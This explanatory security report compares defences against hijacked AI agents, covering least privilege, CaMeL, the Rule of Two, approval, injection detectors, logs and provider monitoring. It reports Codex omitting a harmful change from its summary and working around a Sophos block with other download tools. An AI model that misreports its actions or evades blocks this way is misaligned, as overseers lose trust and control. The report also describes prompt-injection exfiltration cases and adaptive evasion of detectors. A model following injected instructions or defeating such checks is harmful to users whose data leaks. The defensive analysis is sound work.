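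Least privilege therefore suits agents well in principle, but much of what is needed to apply it to them is still new. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presented NIST's draft ideas in February. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises the replies to NIST's earlier request for information. Companies such as Okta and Cloudflare supported separate agent identities that an organisation can revoke quickly, and respondents agreed that NIST's existing identity rules were a good foundation but incomplete for agents.

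### Unused tools and outbound traffic

Removing unused tools works for agents much as it does for other software. A company can uninstall agents that nobody needs, disconnect the others from mail or calendars they don't use, and disable the models built into browsers. Agents are easier to remove than PowerShell because Windows and its administrators don't yet depend on them in the same way.

The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive job needs an agent. The company might be able to drop the job or do it in a less risky way. An ordinary program that copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet can have bugs, but it won't follow instructions written in an invoice.

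Outbound controls also carry over directly to agents. A hijacked agent that can reach only a few destinations has few ways to send out data or fetch malware, even if its model follows every instruction the attacker gives. As with older software, an attacker may still be able to use a permitted destination.

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so the service's address was on its list of permitted destinations. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on the same service. Anthropic concluded that permitting an address means permitting everything an agent can do there. It now checks whose credentials each request carries as well as where the request is going. CISA's older advice against permitting every address at a large cloud provider rests on similar reasoning.

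| Older defence | Form for agents | Does it carry over? | Earlier case where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlisting programs | Lists of permitted tools, actions and destinations | Only in the new form | Agentjacking, if the agent could install only approved packages |
| Restricted language modes | Sandboxes and smaller tool sets | Yes, with wider coverage | The instruction file in the Downloads folder, by limiting what the agent could change |
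| Least privilege | Separate identities and short-lived credentials | Yes, but it needs new systems | The Nx attack, where most stolen tokens worked for days |
| Removing unused tools | Removing agents, connections and built-in models | Directly | The AI searches in the Nx attack |
| Controlling outbound traffic | Short lists of permitted destinations | Directly, except where attackers can use a permitted service | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's download of its backdoor |

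### CaMeL

A sandbox applies the same limits whether the agent is acting on its user's request or on a stranger's email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks which of the two the agent is acting on. David C describes it as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through system design.

CaMeL uses two models. One plans the work without seeing any outside text, and the other reads outside text but can't use tools. Suppose the clerk asks an assistant to find a supplier's new address in its latest email and send it to the warehouse.

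1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and a list of tools. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the email, extract the address and send the address to the warehouse.
2. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, runs the plan and fetches the email.
3. The reading model receives the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as information from the supplier's email.
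5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the label and the recipient against the company's rules. The rules allow the warehouse to receive a supplier's address, so the message goes out.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to send the payroll records to an outsider. The instruction might mislead the reading model, but that model can only return text. The planning model never receives the instruction, and its program has no step that opens the payroll records. If another task involved those records, a rule could stop the interpreter from sending them to an address that came from an email.

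The supplier can still put a false address in the email, and the assistant will pass it on to the warehouse. CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions much better than it protects the accuracy of the information the agent handles.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible-looking email containing secrets, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, but the paper warns that some of Python's features make it hard to guarantee where information will end up. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

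*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on newer models doing the AgentDojo tasks. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of its tasks, and attacks succeeded in roughly 35% to 50% of tests. With CaMeL or DRIFT, attack success rates were mostly below 3%, but several models completed fewer than half of their tasks even without an attack. Some of these were small models that might have done poorly anyway. Still, the results suggest that this kind of protection can make agents much less useful, and that the size of the reduction depends heavily on the model.

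Writing a whole plan in advance is hard when the agent has to react to what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has to include branches for what the screen might show, and a separate model reads the screenshots. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together.

### The Rule of Two

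Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that developers can apply without building a new kind of agent. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes content from untrusted sources
- it can access private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

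The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" and a similar rule for the Chromium browser project. It widens Willison's third condition, the ability to send data out, because a hijacked agent without that ability may still be able to delete files or make a payment.

Meta's main example is an email assistant. If it reads messages from strangers, has access to the whole inbox and can send email freely, a malicious message could make it forward the user's private correspondence. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted people, removing its access to private data, or requiring approval before it writes to anyone new. Copilot had all three risky properties when EchoLeak worked, as did many of the coding agents in the agentjacking test.

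An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by searching the web without access to private data. It can then switch to internal systems if it permanently loses its ability to communicate externally. By then it may have read a malicious page, but it can't send anything to the page's author.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover every harm. For example, an agent without private data could still send spam. The rule also gives little protection against an intruder using the clerk's account. A company may treat the clerk's requests as trusted and let the agent use private data and communicate externally. The agent would then satisfy the rule while carrying out the intruder's requests.

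When a job needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work on its own, and its actions should be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

### Human approval

The joint guidance also calls for human approval before actions that could do serious damage or are difficult to reverse, such as deleting important records. The agencies say a system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could try to persuade it that no action needed approval.

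Asking for approval too often makes people careless, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of these are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading them. To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

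The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode missed only six of the commands that the testers rejected, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but none of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their employer's systems. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that reviewers would have to be much more careful to close it.

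People seem to pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Many of the plan rejections may be about quality rather than safety. Even so, it would make sense to ask people about a few important decisions and leave routine ones to a sandbox or an automated check.

An automated check also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. In another test, by the company Trajectory Labs, none of the hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Without the check, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this test could show little benefit.

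OpenAI says a model that reviews actions should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. A payment system, for example, can enforce a maximum amount itself and use the reviewing model to flag suspicious payments below that limit.

### Refusals and filters

Unlike PowerShell, an AI agent can be trained to refuse malicious instructions. This training can be very effective against hidden instructions, at least on a single attempt. On the benchmark from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. The success rate was 5% to 6% when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adjust them.

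It is much less effective when the harmful request seems to come from the user. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the instructions 25 times, and Claude complied 24 times.

Anthropic says the model's protections depend on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. It says a human contractor would have followed them too. An intruder using the clerk's account has a similar advantage, because the commands come from an authorised account. Only keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outside address would have worked.

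Many published filters for prompt injection have failed under adaptive testing, in which attackers keep changing their text until it gets through. David C advises companies to be suspicious of any product that promises to stop prompt injection and to look for suppliers who can explain how their products reduce the risk.

### Do strict limits make agents useless?

People use agents because agents can adapt to what they find, and many of these defences restrict that ability. David C passes on an especially strict rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to company files. This would have prevented EchoLeak, but the assistant also couldn't use those files to draft a reply. The rule's author acknowledged that it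 would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", The Record reports.

Research on other defences supports the objection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 41 defences and found that 34 could not handle tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. Coding agents routinely do this kind of work, but these defences keep the agent to the user's original request, even when the user has told it to take further directions from a file.

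Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. If this is too much trouble, users may avoid the limits altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

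A firm boundary can give an agent more freedom inside it. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before every action that the sandbox made safe. A programmer can leave the agent to work alone instead of approving each command.

Companies also give agents more access than many jobs need. In one of OpenAI's examples, a coding agent may read a private project, run tests and propose a correction, but it can't put the correction into use. A malicious instruction in the project might waste the agent's time or lead it to propose a harmful change, but someone would still have to accept it. The company loses little by requiring this approval, because it would probably want a colleague to review the code anyway.

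These replies work better for coding than for an assistant that answers outside email using private documents. That job requires all three properties in Meta's rule, so the company has to accept frequent approvals, a less useful assistant or some remaining risk. Meta says the rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

Official advice and company practice differ on how much risk to accept. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Until security standards mature, they want organisations to put containing damage ahead of efficiency. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have refused a year earlier. It argues that as agents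 become more useful, organisations lose more by not using them.

Anthropic does set limits, and in April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release. It also has engineers who can test its barriers and repair them when they fail. Many of the organisations the agencies are addressing, such as small water utilities, have no such engineers, so the cautious advice suits them better.

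## Detecting a hijacked agent

An attacker can do a lot of harm with only the permissions an agent needs for its job, so organisations also have to notice when an agent has been hijacked. The detection methods they developed for PowerShell all have versions for agents, but some of these versions work much better than others.

### Agent logs

To detect a hijacked agent, an organisation first has to know which agents it has. Employees may install a coding agent themselves or write a short script that calls a model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for such agents on Windows computers. It reads records Windows already keeps, such as lists of running programs and the internet addresses the computer has recently looked up. Each record is weak evidence alone, so the program combines them and shows an analyst the reasons for each finding. It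 finds agents that nobody approved, which is different from finding hijacked agents.

An agent's equivalent of PowerShell's script logging is a record of the user's prompts, the model's tool calls and their results. The ordinary program around the model can write this record because every tool call passes through it. An investigator can learn more from this record than from a script log, since it includes the original request and the text the model read before it acted. It might show, for example, that an assistant opened a supplier's email and then searched for payroll records.

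The log would not show why the assistant did this, because nothing in it connects the search to a particular sentence the model read. An investigator has to infer the cause from the order of events. Asking the agent may not help, because the attacker's instructions can also affect its answer. MITRE's *AI Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that attackers may tell an agent not to report its actions to the user. In NVIDIA's test, Codex left the harmful change out of its summary.

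The log also may not show who made the request. If an intruder types into the clerk's assistant, the log records the request under the clerk's account. If malware such as QUIETVAULT starts a developer's agent and gives it an order, the order can look like it came from the developer.

Users see even less than the log shows. The security company Sysdig recorded a coding agent running its loop five times in ten seconds. The developer saw one response, while the operating system recorded 64 program launches.

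Attackers may also falsify the records. In an example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a coding agent uses records of past successes to choose software libraries. An attacker sends false reports that make a malicious library look reliable, and the agent starts recommending it. The paper suggests comparing the events each computer sent with those that reached the central system. CISA's advice to keep logs where nobody can rewrite them also applies. Agent logs need restricted access too, because they may contain the confidential documents the agent opened.

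Logging therefore carries over well as a way to reconstruct what an agent did. It is much less useful for establishing who was responsible.

### One file search in three records

Suppose the clerk asks an assistant whether the company has paid a supplier's March invoice. The assistant opens the supplier's latest email, which contains hidden instructions, and then searches the finance folder for files with "salary" in their names. An analyst could see this search in three ways.

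| Record | What the analyst sees | Does it look wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Process event | The assistant's program started a file search from the clerk's account | No, because it does this many times a day |
| Tool call | The assistant searched the finance folder for "salary" | Not clearly, because an accounts clerk may need salary files |
| Tool call with the original request | The clerk asked about an invoice, and the assistant searched for salary files | Yes, because the search has nothing to do with the invoice |

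An analyst can spot the mismatch only by comparing the agent's actions with the clerk's request. If the log also contains the email, the analyst can see where the agent probably got the idea to look for salaries.

*HARDE* (2026) describes a similar case from a simulated test. A user asked an agent to upload new files to GitHub, and an instruction in one of the files led the agent to propose inviting a new collaborator to the project. Programmers often invite collaborators, so a rule based only on that action might have allowed it. A monitor that read the whole session traced the invitation to the file and blocked it, and the agent then finished the upload. The case shows how such a monitor works but not how often it succeeds.

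This comparison would not expose an intruder who has the clerk's password and asks the assistant for the salary files, because the request and the search would match. The analyst would need other evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar place. A mismatch can also be innocent. If the clerk asks why costs have risen, a good assistant may well look at salaries without being told to.

### Scanning text before the model reads it

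AMSI lets antivirus software check a script before PowerShell runs it. For agents, the closest equivalent is a detector, usually a small AI model, that checks each email, web page or other tool result before the agent's model reads it. The detector can discard suspicious text or stop the task and ask a person.

Malicious instructions are harder to detect in ordinary language than in code. A script that reads passwords from another program's memory has to use certain functions, and few legitimate scripts need them. But a request to forward a report may be normal in an email from a manager and an attack in an email from a stranger, even if the wording is identical.

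The most useful public measurements come from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026). Liu tested fifteen detectors on simulated agent work from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a model, which produced results known to be harmless, then added published attacks and replayed the calls.

The table shows six of the detectors. In the false-alarm columns, each detector runs at its normal setting, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless results. For the other columns, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless results.

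| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

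Across the fifteen detectors, the false-alarm rate for individual results ranged from zero to more than 90%. False alarms add up over a task because an agent usually reads several results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless results, which was enough to stop 69% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that merely confirmed a password change.

PIGuard did well on another benchmark, BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of attacks at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, but not the attacks Liu used to test it. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on similar text, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test attacks. A company choosing a detector therefore learns little from a good benchmark score unless the benchmark resembles what its own agents read.

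Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. Suppose a company's agents read a million results a month, 100 of which contain attacks. A detector with Horizon-Labs' AgentDojo figures would catch about 82 of the attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more attacks.

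Liu regards the detection rates as upper limits because the attacks did not adapt to detection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a small test in which a detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of 20 after the attacker adapted to it. Twenty attempts are too few to give a precise rate, but such a large drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the detector raised false alarms on 339 harmless prompts from three to thirteen.

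*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests web-browsing agents against attacks that change after each failure. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant may never see how it responded, and so may have no way to adjust the attack.

Attackers can also target the detectors. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* reports that Google found malware containing text meant to disrupt AI security scanners.

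Scanning can also be used to detect hijacked agents, but it is less dependable for language than for code. The best detectors are worth using where false alarms are rare, alongside defences such as CaMeL that don't depend on recognising an attack.

### Checking actions before they run

Software can also check what the agent is about to do. Unlike an email, a tool call has a fixed form, usually with a named tool and details such as a file or a recipient. A rule can therefore block payments to new accounts without any analysis of the message that led to the payment.

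Deciding whether an otherwise normal action fits the user's request takes more judgement. Microsoft recommends several checks for this, including separate agents that review inputs and outputs, and "plan drift detection", which looks for steps that depart from the intended task. Anthropic's auto mode also checks actions, but its result in the study with professional testers doesn't show how often it would stop a harmless command.

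Giving a checker the user's request doesn't always help. Liu gave two general-purpose models the request along with each tool result. The models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate, fewer than the best specialised detectors. When Liu also gave the request to Sheltron, one of the small detectors, its false-alarm rate on harmless τ-bench results rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

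These results don't rule out the idea. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, and Liu tried only one set of instructions for the general-purpose models. The models also checked text coming into the agent, whereas the analyst in the salary example compared the request with the agent's action. A fair test of that comparison would report both the hijackings it caught and the legitimate work it interrupted.

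### Behavioural baselines

A baseline works best when people and programs behave predictably, but a coding agent may run commands, install software and edit files every day, and may do each job differently.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of activity on Windows computers in June 2026, in which ordinary coding agents set off rules that the security company had written to catch intruders. Among the rules that blocked an action, those about access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of detections and those about running code for 28.8%. Sophos counted affected computers, so an agent that repeated the same action on one machine did not inflate the figures.

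In one case, Claude Code decrypted login data saved in a browser it was controlling through an add-on. Sophos thought this was almost certainly harmless but wanted its software to keep blocking it, since stealing browser logins looks the same. In another, Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a built-in Windows program that intruders also use for downloads. When Sophos's software blocked it, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another built-in program. Defenders used to take that kind of persistence as a sign that a person was at the keyboard.

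These percentages are shares of the detections, so they don't show what proportion of computers with agents set off a rule or how many of the detections involved a real attack. Sophos says the change in normal activity is not yet large.

A security team could make exceptions for known agents, but someone who hijacked one would benefit from them too. Overly broad exceptions for PsExec carried the same risk. Sophos recommends adjusting some detection rules and leaving others in place even when the agent's purpose is innocent.

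General-purpose agents therefore weaken baselines more than they weaken any other older method. Baselines should still work reasonably well for an agent with a narrow job. If an assistant only matches invoices with payments, a search for salary files is unusual whatever the reason.

### Records of what started the agent

Security software also records which program started which. These records remain useful when malware launches an agent, as QUIETVAULT did. Developers usually start a coding agent from a terminal or an editor, so an agent that starts from a package's installation script, in a mode that skips the user's approval, deserves attention even if nobody can read its prompt.

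The process records could also help detect altered settings such as those MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used. They would show the download as a program that Claude Code's software had started, but the model would not have requested it. An analyst who compared these records with the agent's log might therefore find a program with no matching tool call.

They are less helpful once the agent is running. The security company Elastic investigated a developer's Mac on which a Claude Code session had set up a connection that made part of the computer reachable from outside. The steps appeared as ordinary process, file and network events under the coding agent. An analyst could see that the agent was involved, but the developer might have asked it to set up the connection.

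Prompt injection, which the SANDWORM_MODE worm used, gives an analyst even less to notice than malware that starts an agent itself, because the user starts the agent normally. Analysts can use process records to detect malware that starts an agent in almost the same way as they detect living-off-the-land attacks, but these records can't show that an email has changed what a running agent is doing.

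### What a model's provider can see

When an agent uses a remote model, the model's provider receives requests from all its customers and can refuse a request or close an account. Microsoft has no comparable control over PowerShell. An intruder can run it on a victim's computer without sending the commands to Microsoft, and Microsoft can't withdraw it from that intruder alone.

Anthropic used automated checks and staff investigations to find the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year-long study to 56% in the second. Better detection may partly explain the increase. Anthropic has since updated its automated checks to look for the behaviour it found in the riskiest accounts. On its most capable models, it also blocks individual requests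 for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware.

These were the attackers' own accounts, so closing them caused the victims no inconvenience. A hijacked agent uses its victim's account, so a provider that closes the account stops the attacker but also takes the agent away from the people who rely on it. Blocking only the malicious request would do less damage.

A provider is in the best position to notice an attack that uses many victims' agents. QUIETVAULT, for example, used only a few wordings of its request on hundreds of systems. Each victim could see only one copy, but a provider might see the same unusual request arrive from many unconnected customers within a few hours and could block it for all of them.

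The provider has less chance of noticing an intruder who asks one company's assistant for its salary files. The employer knows whether the employee handles salaries or normally works from that location, but the provider may not. Each has part of the evidence, so they need to share information. If the model runs on the user's device, the provider has no evidence to share because the requests never reach it.

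Guru and colleagues' figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so they don't measure how many attackers this monitoring missed or how many honest customers it wrongly blocked. No provider appears to have published detection rates for hijacked customer agents.

### Security products and MITRE's catalogues

Makers of endpoint security software, which monitors individual computers, have begun to add features for agents. As of June, Microsoft's Defender could discover AI tools on a computer and help protect a narrow range of agents from abuse (Miller, 2026, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*). Both features were still in preview and required Microsoft's more expensive licence.

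CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) describes a broader product for detecting and responding to attacks on AI across personal computers, cloud systems and online business software. This is the vendor's own description. There do not yet seem to be independent tests comparing how often such products catch hijacked agents or raise false alarms.

Security teams also use catalogues of known attacks to check what they can detect. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for attacks in general and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 of their observations into version 18 of ATT&CK, but that version had no entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack by itself.

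MITRE has since expanded ATT&CK's coverage of AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that version 19 included entries for attackers' own use of AI, covering those who consult public AI services or use AI to generate content. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates version 20 to 13 October and lists AI techniques among its main additions. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* identifies two of them as direct and indirect prompt injection. ATT&CK puts both under "Execution", the same heading as PowerShell.

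ATLAS describes hijacked agents in more detail. Its "AI Agent" entry covers attackers who use agents already on the victim's system to receive and carry out commands, which is by definition living off the land. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers the kind of tampering MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE carried out. Zenity, which helped write ATLAS's first techniques for agents, describes another technique in which the attacker makes an agent send out data through the agent's own tools, such as email. Agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

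*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how researchers mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can work without continuous supervision. They looked for techniques that attackers depended on, where a defender might interrupt the attack. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has also developed practice attacks, including prompt injection against company chatbots, that organisations can use to test their defences.

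A catalogue entry gives defenders a shared name for an attack but doesn't detect it. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attacks to countermeasures through the things they both affect, such as files or processes. In August 2026, it still had no such links for the "AI Agent" entry.
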